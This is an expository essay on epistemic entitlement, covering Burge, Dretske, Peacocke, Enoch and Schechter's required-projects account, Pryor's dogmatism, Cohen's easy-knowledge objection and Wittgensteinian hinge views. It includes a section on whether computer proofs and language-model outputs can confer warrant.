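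John McDowell grants that animals and small children have a kind of perceptual knowledge without reasons, but holds that adult knowledge is different because adults can easily think "I see that there is an apple", which he counts as a reason. Burge replies that someone who uses this thought as a reason must know how to respond to objections, for instance by withdrawing it when she hears that the apple is wax. He doubts that every adult can do this for every perceptual belief. Graham and Pedersen add that Anna would then need warrant for believing that she sees the apple. That belief is not self-evident, and she does not seem to have inferred it, so they think Burge's first argument applies again.

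The second argument also assumes that the child's belief has the same kind of warrant as an adult's. An opponent could deny this, saying that the child registers where the ball is much as a thermometer registers the temperature, and that questions of warrant arise only for people who can reflect. But this would leave much of what adults believe without warrant too, since they seldom reflect on what they see.

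Burge does not answer the sceptic with either argument, and does not intend to. Suppose Anna is entitled to believe that she has hands. If she has hands, she is not a handless brain in a vat, so she could apparently gain warrant for dismissing that possibility just by drawing the inference. This looks as easy as Roxanne's method of testing her petrol gauge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is unclear what Burge would say about such inferences.

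### Relying on one's own reasoning

Even a person who has reasons may depend on entitlements when she uses them. If Anna infers from her brother's missing car that he is out, her premises are reasons for the conclusion, but she also relies on a pattern of inference. Majors explains that when a thinker understands why a pattern leads from truths to truths, the pattern becomes part of her justification. When she doesn't understand why, she may still be entitled to use it. He suggests that all generalisation from experience may rest on entitlement in this way, because even philosophers do not understand well enough why it works.

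A long argument also depends on memory. Burge describes a kind of memory that preserves earlier conclusions, together with their warrant, for later use. It adds no premise to the argument. A mathematician who relies on a lemma she proved this morning infers the theorem from the lemma, without writing in her proof that she remembers proving it. She is entitled to rely on her memory without testing it. The same is true of Anna, but only if her memory is in fact reliable.

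Burge's *Our Entitlement to Self-Knowledge* (1996) is about critical reasoning, in which a person thinks about her beliefs as beliefs and changes them when her reasons turn out to be poor. A child can reason without doing this. Suppose Anna believes that her brother is in Spain, and also that she saw him at the station this morning. To deal with the conflict, she has to judge that she holds both beliefs. If she had no warrant for such judgements, noticing the conflict would give her no reason to give up either belief. Burge concludes that people can be critical reasoners only if they are entitled to judgements about their own thoughts. *Burge on our privileged access to the external world* reconstructs the argument with a general principle: if a person must hold a belief to be a critical reasoner, she is warranted in holding it because it has that role.

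The principle is open to doubt, because needing a belief does not make it true. Burge later added an explanation, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* summarises. He argues that a person can go wrong in the relevant judgements about her own mind only if she misuses her ability to make them or it malfunctions, whereas trick lighting can deceive someone whose eyes are working perfectly. If this is right, the warrant for such judgements is more closely connected with truth than the warrant for perceptual beliefs. But it covers only Anna's judgements about which beliefs and reasons she has. She could be right that she believes her brother is in Spain because of a postcard, and still be a poor judge of how strongly a postcard supports such a belief.

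### Taking other people's word

According to Burge's Acceptance Principle, a person is entitled to accept what is presented to her as true if she understands it and has no stronger reason not to. If a stranger tells Anna that the museum closes at five, she may believe him without first collecting evidence that strangers tell the truth. Burge denies that her warrant has to come from an inference about how often such people have been right.

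Burge argues for the principle in three steps: intelligible speech is a sign of thought, thought is a sign of a rational source, and rational sources can be relied on, other things being equal, to present the truth. The third step is the most doubtful, since a swindler is also rational and may have good reasons to lie. The principle allows Anna to reject a swindler's word if she has grounds for suspicion, but a skilled swindler will avoid giving her any.

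At first Burge also thought that someone could know a fact from another person's word purely a priori, without any support from sense experience. He compared hearing the words with remembering the earlier steps of a proof. According to Malmgren's *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, he held that each process merely preserves a thought for later use and adds nothing to its warrant. He later called this a large mistake. He had relied on the fact that a hearer can keep her warrant even when she misperceives an utterance, but he came to think she can do so only because people may presume that perception is generally reliable. He kept the Acceptance Principle but concluded that warrant from other people's words is always at least slightly empirical.

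### Computer proofs and language models

In *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), Burge applied similar ideas to computers. His example was the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1977 by reducing it to a check of 1,834 graphs, which are networks of points and lines. The check took a supercomputer more than a month, and nobody could go through it by hand. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians therefore knew the theorem only empirically, because they had to assume that carefully written programs are reliable, which they could know only from experience.

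Burge disagreed. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, explain his answer through the comparison with memory. Appel and Haken knew what the program was doing at each stage, and it checked each graph as they would have, only faster. Burge therefore classed the computer with memory as a resource for reason. A thermometer is not such a resource, because someone who trusts it goes beyond reasoning. He concluded that Appel and Haken had an a priori entitlement to accept the printouts without using the reliability of computers as a premise, though they would have lost it if they had learned that the machine was faulty.

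Duede and Davey accept this conclusion, but they also say that people had to test the computer and the program to establish that they could carry out the reasoning. They maintain that these tests are not the final ground for accepting the theorem. But if nobody could responsibly have relied on the machine before testing it, it is hard to see the entitlement as wholly independent of evidence. People do not acquire their memories through such testing, which weakens the comparison with memory.

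Burge contrasted the computer with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody else can follow. A good track record could give other people inductive grounds for believing her, but not the kind of warrant that Appel and Haken had. In a 2025 paper in *Philosophy of Science*, Duede and Davey argue that large language models are like the genius in this respect. Their outputs may be perfectly intelligible, but nobody can say what procedure produced them. The same is true of other deep neural networks, programs that learn from examples. Duede and Davey imagine one that has never been wrong about whether a graph needs more than four colours. If it passed all 1,834 graphs, mathematicians would have strong inductive grounds for believing the theorem, but no a priori warrant.

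Duede and Davey describe two ways around this limit. People can check the result themselves, as they did when a language model helped researchers find a set of 512 points in eight dimensions with a particular property. The largest such set known before had 496 points. When a proof is too long for people to check, a proof-checking program can check it line by line. People who understand how the checker works are entitled to accept its result, even though they can follow neither the model nor the proof. This works only for questions with formal proofs. When a model cannot produce one, Duede and Davey see no way to get more than inductive support from its answer.

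Burge's argument for the Acceptance Principle depends on a rational source, so the principle covers a chatbot's answers only if the language model is such a source or passes on the work of one. It is not enough that the answers are intelligible and read as statements of fact. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and colleagues (2025) reach a stricter conclusion on different grounds. They argue that nobody can hold a machine to account for what it produces, and that its "assertions" can justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for them.

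### Dretske on beliefs that nobody can avoid

Fred Dretske bases entitlement on the fact that people cannot help forming some beliefs. When Anna looks at a bright screen, she believes that one is in front of her before she can decide whether to believe it. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so she has no duty to withhold this belief. Dretske writes, "We have a right to accept what we are powerless to reject." As with Wright's entitlements, she need not know that she has this right.

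Dretske limits this right to beliefs that a responsible person could not have avoided in the circumstances, so finding a belief irresistible is not enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the analogy of a drunk driver who cannot stop in time to avoid an accident but should have taken a taxi. Similarly, someone who ignores good evidence that her "screen" is a poster has no right to the resulting belief.

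Michael Williams objects that a right that evidence can remove must come with some duties. If a friend challenges Anna's belief, she seems to lose her right to it until she can answer him. Another difficulty is that Dretske's argument may show only that Anna is blameless. Someone brought up to believe in witches may be unable to doubt that they exist. Nobody should blame her, but this hardly counts in favour of the belief. Dretske could say that a responsible person would have questioned it. He would then need an account of what people ought to question, and being unable to doubt something would no longer settle whether they are entitled to believe it.

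### Peacocke on concepts and rational transitions

Christopher Peacocke agrees with Burge that entitlement requires a tendency towards truth, but does not think this is enough. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whenever a man sees a cardinal fly overhead, a quirk makes him judge that the St. Louis Cardinals have won their baseball game. By coincidence, he sees these birds only on days when the team wins. His judgements are reliable but irrational. According to Peacocke, a person is entitled to move from one mental state to another only if the nature of those states and their contents explains why such moves tend to lead to the truth.

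This explanation partly concerns what it takes to possess the concepts in a thought, since they are part of its content. To have the concept "and", a person must be willing to infer "it is cold and wet" from "it is cold" and "it is wet". The meaning of "and" also guarantees that if both premises are true, the conclusion is true. The same fact about the concept explains both why people reason this way and why they are right to do so. In *The Realm of Reason* (2004), Peacocke extends this form of explanation to perception, induction and moral belief.

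Perception is harder, because an experience of something round does not guarantee that anything round is there. Peacocke argues that when the senses and surroundings are normal, something round causes such an experience, and that this is part of what makes it an experience of roundness. An experience of someone as a soldier is different, because it also depends on knowing how soldiers dress. Peacocke then asks why anyone has states as complex as perceptual experiences. Good explanations, he says, account for complex things by simpler ones, as the packing of water molecules explains the six-fold symmetry of snowflakes. He thinks the best explanation of perceptual experiences is that natural selection produced systems that represent the world mostly correctly. A deceiving demon would explain less, because its own mind would be just as complex.

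This argument is meant to work without evidence from the senses. Ralph Wedgwood objects that Darwin could then have discovered that he had evolved by natural selection without making any observations. A sceptic could also deny that simpler explanations are more likely to be true. The case of "and" avoids both difficulties, but it helps only with inferences tied this closely to a concept. Generalising from past experience does not seem to be one of them, since a person could fully understand "all emeralds are green" and still refuse to infer it from a sample.

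### Warrant that the thinker cannot detect

The main objection to theories like Burge's is that a person may have warrant, or lack it, without being able to tell. Two people could have the same experiences and reason in the same way, yet only one might have warrant. If Anna wants to know whether to trust her memory, telling her that she is entitled to trust it if it is reliable does not help. Someone whose judgement had been manipulated without her knowledge would be no more able to tell whether to trust it.

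In Laurence BonJour's best-known example, a man called Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects. He has no evidence for or against the existence of clairvoyance, and none that he has the power himself. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York, and he is right. BonJour thinks the belief is irrational because, from Norman's own point of view, nothing supports it.

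Burge's theory need not imply that Norman has an entitlement. It requires a natural competence with the right history, and a power that Norman acquired from a blow on the head would not qualify. But if clairvoyance had evolved among his ancestors because it gave them true beliefs about distant places, his belief would seem to meet Burge's conditions, although it would feel the same to him. A defender could reply that Norman has a defeater either way, because any sensible adult has reason to distrust a conviction that has no apparent source. That reply would not apply to a small child with the same power who is too young to know that such convictions are suspicious. Dretske faces a different problem, because on his view Norman has a right to his belief if he could not responsibly have resisted it, whether or not his clairvoyance is reliable.

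Simple reliabilism faces the opposite difficulty with the victim of a deceiving demon. Suppose a demon removes Anna's brain while she sleeps and feeds it experiences just like those she would have had. She wakes, seems to see an apple, and believes it is there. Her faculties are now unreliable, so simple reliabilism implies that she has lost her warrant. Yet most people feel that she is as reasonable as she was the day before. Burge agrees that she keeps her entitlement, because her perceptual states are of types that were reliable in the environment that gave them their content.

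Peter Graham, Pedersen's co-author, defends this verdict by appeal to biological function. A healthy heart that surgeons keep beating outside the body still beats as it should, even though it circulates no blood. Anna's visual system has the function of reliably producing true beliefs, because such systems survived partly by doing so. Like the heart, it is still working normally, and the fault lies in its surroundings. Graham identifies her warrant with this normal functioning, so she keeps the warrant even when her visual system is no longer reliable.

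His reply also connects warrant with truth, since a system has this function only if it was once reliable. But it makes warrant depend on the system's history. A brain that came together by chance a minute ago could have experiences exactly like Anna's. It would have no ancestors, so nothing would have selected its visual system for accuracy. On Graham's account it wouldn't be entitled to believe that there is an apple on the table, although it would have the same apparent memories as Anna and be just as confident.

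## Enoch and Schechter: methods needed for projects that reason requires

A person who came into existence by chance a minute ago would need to make sense of her surroundings and decide what to do just as much as Anna does. A theory that bases warrant on what people need their faculties for, instead of on where the faculties came from, could therefore treat both people alike. David Enoch and Joshua Schechter propose such a theory in *How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?* (2008). They use "justification" broadly enough to include what Burge calls entitlement, and they mean by it, roughly, that a person is forming her beliefs responsibly.

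### Why some methods and not others

Suppose Anna comes home to find her kitchen window broken and a football on the floor. She concludes that someone kicked the ball through the window, because that best explains what she sees. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. She could instead have ranked the possible explanations and accepted one near the bottom, for instance that the glass cracked in the cold and a burglar left the ball. Enoch and Schechter call this kind of rule "Inference to the Third Worst Explanation".

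Enoch and Schechter accept that justification has to end somewhere, and that Anna needs no argument for her basic methods. But this does not explain why she may use the first rule and not the second, because a person who believes whatever he would like to be true could also say that justification has to end somewhere. So could someone who infers from "If it has rained, the street is wet" and "The street is wet" that it has rained. Enoch and Schechter find it highly implausible that nothing explains why some methods are justified and others are not. They want a principled distinction that also shows the good methods in a favourable light, so that people would accept it as relevant to whether a belief is justified.

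### The two conditions

They propose that a thinker is prima facie justified in using a method as basic if reason requires her to pursue some project and two conditions hold:

1. It is possible for her to succeed in the project by using the method.
2. It is impossible for her to succeed in the project if the method is ineffective.

"Prima facie" means that something could still defeat the justification. When the conditions hold, they make her justified, whether or not she knows that they hold. Enoch and Schechter leave open whether a method could also be justified in some other way.

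Enoch and Schechter name four projects that reason requires: explaining the world around one, deliberating about what to do, planning for the future, and evaluating one's own patterns of thinking. They think there is something wrong with a person who makes no attempt to understand her surroundings, though she doesn't have to become an amateur scientist. The requirement matters because someone who needs a doubtful method for an optional project can always drop the project. Someone who has to trust astrology to write horoscopes can stop writing them, but she cannot reasonably give up trying to understand the world. What reason requires also depends on a creature's abilities, so an animal that cannot plan may have no duty to do so.

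Succeeding in a project means achieving enough of its aims to make it worthwhile. Anna's eyes are good enough for finding her way around, although she cannot see bacteria. A method is effective if she can succeed by using it. The second condition is therefore that if she can succeed at all, she can succeed with this method, even if other methods would also work. In his 2011 book *Taking Morality Seriously*, Enoch instead writes of a method that people "have to employ", in a passage that Alex Worsnip quotes in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*. Taken literally, this wording would cause a problem that the 2008 wording avoids. Wherever two methods work equally well, nobody would have to use either of them.

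"Possible" refers to what a person can do in an everyday sense, given how she is made. Anna does not gain another way to explain her broken window just because there may be some remote possible world in which mystical contemplation instantly explains everything. Enoch and Schechter could not use "possible as far as she knows" instead, because that would explain justification in terms of knowledge, and so indirectly in terms of justification.

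### The blind man on the mountain path

Enoch and Schechter model their account on a parable by Reichenbach, whose defence of induction also inspired Wright's strategic entitlement. A blind man lost in the mountains finds a trail with his stick. He does not know where it leads, and it may take him over a precipice, but he follows it step by step because it is his only chance of getting out. He is acting responsibly even though he has no evidence that the trail is safe, and it would be unreasonable to stay where he is.

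Anna's use of inference to the best explanation fits the same pattern:

1. Reason requires her to try to make sense of the world.
2. She may succeed by looking for the best explanations. If the world is roughly as it seems, they will often be correct, and she will come to understand a good deal.
3. If this method were ineffective, slightly different ways of ranking explanations would presumably fail too, and human beings have no other way of making the world intelligible. The whole project would then fail.

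Enoch and Schechter conclude that she is justified in using the method before she has any justified belief about how well it works. Their argument depends mostly on the third step, a claim about human abilities that they make plausible but do not prove.

Enoch and Schechter treat other basic methods similarly. Someone who plans to take an umbrella if it rains can carry out her plan only if she can infer, when she sees rain, that it is time to take the umbrella. This inference, from "if P then Q" and P to Q, is called modus ponens, and planning would be hopeless if modus ponens were unreliable. Finding one's way around depends on perception in the same way.

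The parable differs from these cases in that the blind man is justified in following the trail but not in believing that it will save him. Enoch and Schechter explain that he does not need this belief to survive, and that survival is not a project that reason requires. But Anna cannot explain her broken window without accepting some explanation.

### Relying on intuitions about what to do

Enoch and Schechter also count relying on normative intuitions as a basic method. A person has a normative intuition when a claim about what someone ought to do, or about what matters, strikes her as true without her inferring it from anything else. Moral intuitions are one kind. Suppose Anna has promised to visit her brother and then receives a more attractive invitation. It strikes her that she ought to keep her promise. According to Enoch and Schechter, she can deliberate successfully only if she can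 learn what she ought to do, and people can learn this only if their intuitions are reasonably reliable. Deliberating would have little value if what seems best to her had no connection with what is best. On their view, she is therefore prima facie justified in relying on her intuitions, or at least on some privileged class of them. Enoch later used a related argument to defend the existence of objective moral truths.

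Even if the argument succeeds, it supports relying on intuition in general and does not show that any particular intuition is correct. Enoch and Schechter accept that deliberation can be worthwhile even when some of a person's normative judgements are mistaken. They do not say which intuitions belong to the privileged class.

### Threats and a jealous god

The blind man has a practical reason to follow the trail, and critics suspect that Anna's reason for using her methods is also merely practical. McPherson and Plunkett (2014) make this objection in *Deliberative indispensability and epistemic justification*, arguing that being indispensable to deliberation has the wrong kind of connection with truth. Enoch and Schechter reply that they are explaining, as theorists, why justification can start where it does, and that Anna need not use this explanation as a reason for her beliefs. They also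 require much more of a method than usefulness for something she happens to want.

Enoch and Schechter test the reply on a threat. Suppose a powerful enemy will make Anna misperceive everything unless she starts trusting horoscopes. If she starts for this reason, her trust rests on other reasoning, so horoscopes are not a basic method for her and the account does not apply. If she already trusted them as a basic method before the enemy appeared, she still meets neither condition. She comes to understand the world because the enemy does not distort her perception, not by reading horoscopes. And she remains able to understand it by inference to the best explanation, even if the enemy would stop her from exercising that ability.

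The restriction to basic methods therefore matters, and Enoch and Schechter have an independent argument for it. Anna should not rely on a thermometer unless she has some reason to think it is accurate. Since she can get such a reason, it is fair to expect one. But no more fundamental method could give her a reason to trust a basic method, so they think it would be far too strict to call her irresponsible for lacking one. People cannot justify a bad method simply by never supporting it with another. Someone who trusts horoscopes as a basic method still has to meet both conditions.

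A stranger and harder case for Enoch and Schechter involves a jealous god, who arranges things so that Anna will learn many important truths if she practises mystical contemplation but will understand nothing if she looks for the best explanation. She already contemplates, and she knows nothing about the god. Enoch and Schechter say that the verdict depends on the details. If the god supplies the answers, she does not succeed by contemplating. If contemplation works like a kind of perception, it is no longer clear that she is unjustified. They would accept the odd result that she is justified if someone described a case that neither reply covers.

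### Rival methods

Reichenbach's defence of induction did not single out one rule, as the example of "grue" emeralds showed. Enoch and Schechter face a similar problem, since many rules could compete with inference to the best explanation. They give one answer for rules that resemble inference to the best explanation and another for rules that do not.

A similar rule might give slightly more weight to simplicity when ranking explanations. It would probably succeed if the usual rule did, so both count as prima facie justified. Enoch and Schechter accept this because they aim to defend the methods people use, not to show that these are the only good ones. People using other methods may later find reason to prefer one of the two rules. If they don't, two people could draw different conclusions from the same evidence and both be justified.

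A very different rule, such as inference to the third worst explanation, does not meet the first condition, because nobody could make sense of the world by using it. The same reply covers an imaginary community that expects the future to be unlike the past. Its members have seen the sun rise every morning, so they expect it not to rise tomorrow. Even if this way of thinking is so central to them that they have no other way to make predictions, they cannot predict successfully with it, so the account doesn't justify them in using it. Enoch and Schechter describe them as having extremely bad luck.

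To refute these replies, a critic would need a method that is good enough to succeed in a required project but too crazy to be justified. Enoch and Schechter could not think of one and suspected that there is none.

### Thinkers who cannot succeed

The first condition also affects the victim of a deceiving demon. If she has no real chance of understanding the world by looking for the best explanations, she lacks Anna's justification for doing so, although nobody could blame her. Burge and Graham avoid this result. Enoch and Schechter accept it with regret. They point out that she need not succeed in her actual situation, as long as she would succeed in some possible situation close enough to it.

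Enoch and Schechter are more sympathetic to BonJour's clairvoyant. They doubt that a man who depended on clairvoyance to find his way around, as other people depend on sight, would be wrong to rely on it. Their verdict depends on the role clairvoyance plays in his life and does not require him to have evolved ancestors.

### Fermat's theorem in one step

Schechter later described a rule that comes close to the one he and Enoch could not find. In *Small Steps and Great Leaps in Thought* (2019), he imagines friendly aliens who cannot see why Andrew Wiles needed a long proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The aliens infer this directly, using a rule that is as basic for them as modus ponens is for human beings. Told that 13, 16, 17 and 5 are positive whole numbers, they conclude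 without calculating that 13⁵ + 16⁵ is not 17⁵. They are right, although the sum is 1,419,869 and 17⁵ is 1,419,857, a difference of only 12.

Schechter thinks that the aliens are not justified, because the step is too large. The case is a difficult test for several rival theories. The rule never leads from a truth to a falsehood, so reliability does not distinguish it from modus ponens. The aliens might be unable to resist using it, in which case Dretske's view would seem to permit it. Natural selection might even have given it to them. It also does not help to say that people may use any rule that belongs to one of their concepts. French soldiers in the First World War used "boche" as a term of abuse, and the concept licensed the inference from being German to being brutish. Peacocke could exclude that inference because it leads to falsehoods, but he could not exclude the aliens' rule on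 that ground.

Schechter argues that modus ponens is indispensable to required projects but the aliens' rule is not, since the aliens could prove the theorem the long way. The philosopher Sharon Berry had already posed a similar puzzle about creatures who lack any justification for their mathematical assumptions, and concluded in *Default reasonableness and the mathoids* (2013) that indispensability could not distinguish their reasoning from good mathematical reasoning.

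A further example shows why Schechter had to revise the account. Imagine a rule that draws the same conclusions as modus ponens but also lets the thinker conclude, whenever she uses it, that the aliens' rule is sound. Anyone who can plan with modus ponens can plan with this enlarged rule, so it appears to meet both of the 2008 conditions. Yet it would be absurd if planning to take an umbrella justified someone in accepting Fermat's Last Theorem without proof. Schechter's revised account keeps the first condition but replaces the second. A thinker is justified in using a package of rules if she can succeed in a required project with them and the package is sufficiently minimal and not ad hoc. The enlarged rule is not minimal. A version of modus ponens that applies to everything except narwhals makes fewer commitments, but the exception is ad hoc. Schechter considers whole packages because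 one strange rule could otherwise create a need for another. He admits that the key terms still need careful definition, and until they are defined it is hard to be sure that the account permits the right rules.

Schechter also doesn't explain why reason requires people to explain the world but not to collect knock-knock jokes. He suggests that this may be a brute fact, which he finds easier to accept than a brute fact about modus ponens. He may be right, but he would then need a principled distinction between projects instead of between methods. A medium might insist that reason requires people to keep in touch with the dead. Schechter could reply that her methods cannot succeed, but he has no argument that her project is optional.

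### Entitlement without a backing belief

In *Internalism and Entitlement to Rules and Methods* (2020), Schechter applies "entitlement" to methods as well as beliefs. A person is entitled to a method if she is justified in using it as basic, but not because she has justification for believing that it is reliable or otherwise good. He calls such a belief a backing belief. The thermometer example can make it seem that every method needs one.

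Schechter mainly objects that this would leave justification unexplained. A belief is justified because a justified method produced it. If the method were justified only because of a backing belief, that belief would need a justified method too, and so on. The objection would hold even for an infinite mind that held every belief in the series, since nothing would explain why any of them was justified. Wright also thinks people need prior warrant for trusting their faculties, but he can avoid the regress because he does not require that warrant to come from a further method.

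Schechter finds three explanations of entitlement promising. One, like Graham's theory, appeals to properly working faculties. Another, adapted from Ernest Sosa, appeals to skill, such as that of an archer who can shoot well without being able to say how. Schechter prefers the third, his own account of required projects, but does not argue in this discussion that it is better than the others. All three depend on facts that a thinker may be unable to detect. Skill, for example, can depend on surroundings, so an archer who is skilful on Earth might not be skilful on Mars.

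The demon's victim therefore remains a problem, but Schechter doubts that people's reactions to such cases are clear. He imagines someone who hallucinates that something is so because she subconsciously wishes it were. Her belief seems justified to him when he puts himself in her place, but it seems like wishful thinking when he considers her from outside.

### Evidence against a basic method

In a footnote to their 2008 paper, Enoch and Schechter leave open whether someone who justifiably believes that inference to the best explanation is unreliable would lose her justification for using it. Their two conditions do not settle the question. If Anna came to believe this, reason would still require her to explain the world, and she would have no better method. But it also seems irresponsible for her to keep trusting a method she has good reason to think misleading. Wright's definitions settle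 the question, because his entitlements lapse when a person has sufficient reason to doubt what she is trusting.

For deductive rules, Schechter rejects the argument, which some philosophers might make, that a belief in reliability must have supplied the justification if a belief in unreliability can remove it. If Anna had to believe that modus ponens is reliable before she could use it, she would also have to infer from that belief that she may draw her conclusion, and this inference would need support in turn. Schechter's forthcoming paper *Rational Defeat Beyond Belief* distinguishes higher-order evidence, which concerns how well a person is reasoning, from evidence that rebuts or undercuts a belief.

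## Views that reject or do without entitlement

Schechter thinks Anna doesn't need to believe her methods are reliable, but he still has to explain what makes them legitimate, just as Wright and Burge have to explain what makes it legitimate to trust a faculty. Other philosophers think no such elaborate account is needed. Liberals hold that an experience can justify a belief by itself. Some readers of Wittgenstein place people's most basic commitments outside justification, and Richard Foley admits that relying on one's faculties requires a kind of faith. Others think Anna does have evidence that her faculties are reliable.

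### Experience as sufficient by itself

Suppose Anna is walking at night and seems to see a light ahead. James Pryor (2000), in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, holds that this experience immediately justifies her in believing that there is a light. Her justification does not depend on a further belief that her eyes work, or even on her noticing that she is having an experience. Pryor calls this view dogmatism. The justification can still be defeated: if the words "You are a brain in a vat" scrolled across the bottom of her visual field, she would need an independent way of ruling out that she was one before she could go on trusting her eyes.

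Unlike Burge, Pryor believes that the experiences would provide this justification however unreliable they were and whatever their history. On his view, a demon's victim and a brain that formed by chance a minute ago are both as justified as Anna.

Pryor defends the view because it is what people would naturally say. If someone asks Anna what justifies her in believing that she has hands, she will answer that she can see them, and no premise about her experiences seems to be missing. He proposes to keep the view until an objection forces him to give it up. He also limits it to what an experience represents directly. Anna may say that she sees a policeman, but her experience directly represents a figure in a blue coat, and she relies on what she knows about uniforms to conclude that the figure is a policeman. Similarly, Roxanne's experience justifies her in believing that the needle points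 to full but not, by itself, in believing that the tank is full.

Michael Huemer extends the idea beyond perception to memory, reasoning and moral intuition. In *Skepticism and the Veil of Perception* (2001), he argues that whenever something seems to a person to be so, she has at least some justification for believing it, unless she has a defeater. He argues that his opponents defeat themselves, because they reject this principle on the basis of how things seem to them. If seemings do not justify beliefs, they have no justification for rejecting it. But a reliabilist could agree that her own belief came from a seeming and still say that its warrant comes from the reliability of the process behind it. Huemer's argument shows that everyone relies on seemings, but it does not show that seemings themselves provide justification.

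A seeming can also have a bad source. In Susanna Siegel's example, Jill believes for no good reason that Jack is angry with her, and this belief makes his neutral face look angry to her. The liberal seems committed to saying that looking at Jack gives Jill fresh support for her suspicion. Pryor answers a related objection by comparing background beliefs to sunglasses, which change what a person sees without being among her reasons. The comparison explains how Jill's justification could be immediate, but the idea that a baseless belief can gain support from an experience it has coloured is still uncomfortable. The same difficulty would arise for a person whose moral intuitions someone else had deliberately shaped.

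### Cohen's red table

Stewart Cohen objects that liberalism makes some knowledge too easy. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (McBride, 2017) discusses his example, in which Cohen takes his son to buy a red table. His son worries that the table in the shop may be white with red lights shining on it. Cohen replies that it looks red, so it is red, and that if it is red, it is not a white table under red lights. The logic is faultless, so if the table's look is enough to justify the first step, Cohen seems able to rule out a white table under red lights without checking the lights. Whatever he knows about how shops light their furniture also becomes irrelevant, which he finds strange.

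Probability makes the objection sharper. *A Puzzle for Dogmatism* gives an example in which the table is as likely to be red as white, the chance of red light is one in three, and the table looks red unless both it and the light are white. When the table looks red to the father, the probability that it is red rises from 0.5 to 0.75, but the probability of the trick, a white table under red light, also rises, from 0.167 to 0.25.

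This does not depend on the particular numbers. A white table under red light would look red, so the table's looking red cannot count against that possibility. And since a red table is not a white one under red light, the father cannot reasonably be more confident that the table is red than that there is no such trick. If he ends up 75 per cent confident that it is red, he must have been at least 75 per cent confident beforehand that he would not be looking at a white table under red light. Conservatives can say that this prior confidence is what they require.

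Pryor replies in a 2004 paper defending G. E. Moore, who in 1939 held up his hands and concluded that there is an external world. The French translation, *Quel est le problème de l'argument de Moore*, distinguishes two ways an argument can depend on its conclusion. Suppose Anna remembers leaving her car in bay 15 and intends to drive it home. She reasons that she will drive it home, so the car must still be there. This reasoning is worthless because her intention supports the prediction only if she already has reason to think that nobody has towed the car.

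In Pryor's other example, someone who braces herself for something cold may briefly mistake a hot sensation for a cold one. Evidence that Anna is making this mistake would weaken her justification for believing that she feels cold, but she doesn't need to rule the mistake out first. Even a child who has never heard of it can be justified in believing that she feels cold. Pryor thinks the argument from a red look to the absence of trick lighting depends on its conclusion only in this harmless way.

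He attributes its bad reputation to its failure to persuade. If the boy suspects a trick, even for no good reason, he cannot rationally rely on the table's colour until he gives up the suspicion. Someone with baseless doubts about a step in a proof of Pythagoras's theorem is in the same position, but nobody considers this a fault in the proof.

Cohen then changed the example so that the boy has no doubts and just wonders how his father knows. The answer still seems poor. In *The Problem of Easy Knowledge*, McBride (2017) builds on Martin Davies's distinction between deciding what to believe and settling a question. The father may do well at deciding what to believe, since he should believe what follows from his other justified beliefs. But a boy who asks "How do you know?" wants evidence that his father could use while treating the matter as open. McBride adds that the reasoning looks worst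 where better evidence is available. The father could inspect the lamps, but nobody could find out by a similar inspection that she is not a brain in a vat.

These replies explain why the father's answer is unsatisfying, but they do not address the probabilities. Pryor says his full reply to Cohen needs a non-classical theory of probability. Jackson, in *How to Formulate Arguments from Easy Knowledge*, thinks the dispute is really about which belief comes first in the order of justification, and this suggests a simpler answer. Silins, in *Basic Justification and the Moorean Response to the Skeptic*, accepts that Anna's experience does not justify her in believing that she isn't a handless brain in a vat. He thinks she has some other justification for that, which she would have whatever she was seeing. But he denies that this other justification enables her experience to support her belief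 that she has hands. The probabilities show that Anna must have both justifications, but not that one depends on the other.

I find no fault in the probability theory here that would rule Silins's position out.

Silins's reply still requires a source for the other justification, however. He mentions several candidates without choosing between them, including Wright's entitlement and Jonathan Vogel's argument that the real world best explains people's experiences. A liberal who follows him can explain Anna's belief about her hands without entitlement, but may still need entitlement to explain why she can dismiss the possibility that she is a brain in a vat.

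### Hinges, and whether a cult has them too

Wittgenstein wrote the notes that became *On Certainty* in the last eighteen months of his life, partly in response to Moore, who claimed to know that he had hands and that the earth had existed long before his birth. Wittgenstein agreed that nobody could seriously doubt such things, but he thought "know" was the wrong word for them. In a passage that Jensen quotes in *Moorean Foundational Propositions*, he described an "inherited background" against which people tell true from false, and such things belong to it. He compared them to the hinges of a door, which must stay put if the door is to turn.

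Wright took from these notes the idea that inquiry has presuppositions, and argued that we have a warrant for them. Duncan Pritchard thinks they neither have nor need one. In *Epistemic Angst* (2016), he argues that all rational evaluation is local, because a person can assess some of her commitments only by holding others fixed. A general conviction that she is not radically mistaken about the world underlies them all, and her certainty that she has hands is one expression of it. Because she did not reach this conviction by reasoning and would not lose it through reasoning, Pritchard considers it neither rational nor irrational. He agrees with the sceptic that it has no rational support, but denies that this is a failure.

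Hinge theories have difficulty with simple deductions. Smith's *Full Blooded Entitlement* describes someone who sees a friend's tear-stained face and justifiably believes the friend is upset. If the friend is upset, other minds exist. It would be odd to be justified in believing the first claim but not the second, weaker one. Pritchard keeps the principle behind this objection, but only by exempting the cases in which it causes trouble. He answers that it applies only to beliefs a person could acquire by deduction. In his view, nobody comes to accept that there are other minds by deducing it from a friend's tears, and a commitment that does not respond to reasons is not a belief in the relevant sense.

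In *Extended Rationality* (2015), Annalisa Coliva treats hinges as part of rationality. She agrees with Pritchard that nobody has a warrant for them, but points out that people could not form or revise beliefs on the evidence of their senses without assuming that there is a physical world. Since this practice is part of being rational, so are the assumptions that make it possible. Similarly, a chess player can follow the rule that bishops move diagonally without playing badly, even though playing well cannot justify the rule. Smith counts an earlier version of Coliva's view as a weak form of entitlement, so her position is close to Wright's.

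Suppose the members of a cult believe that their founder's dreams are never wrong. They grew up with this belief and use it to settle disputes. When a dream seems to have been wrong, they conclude that someone misheard it.

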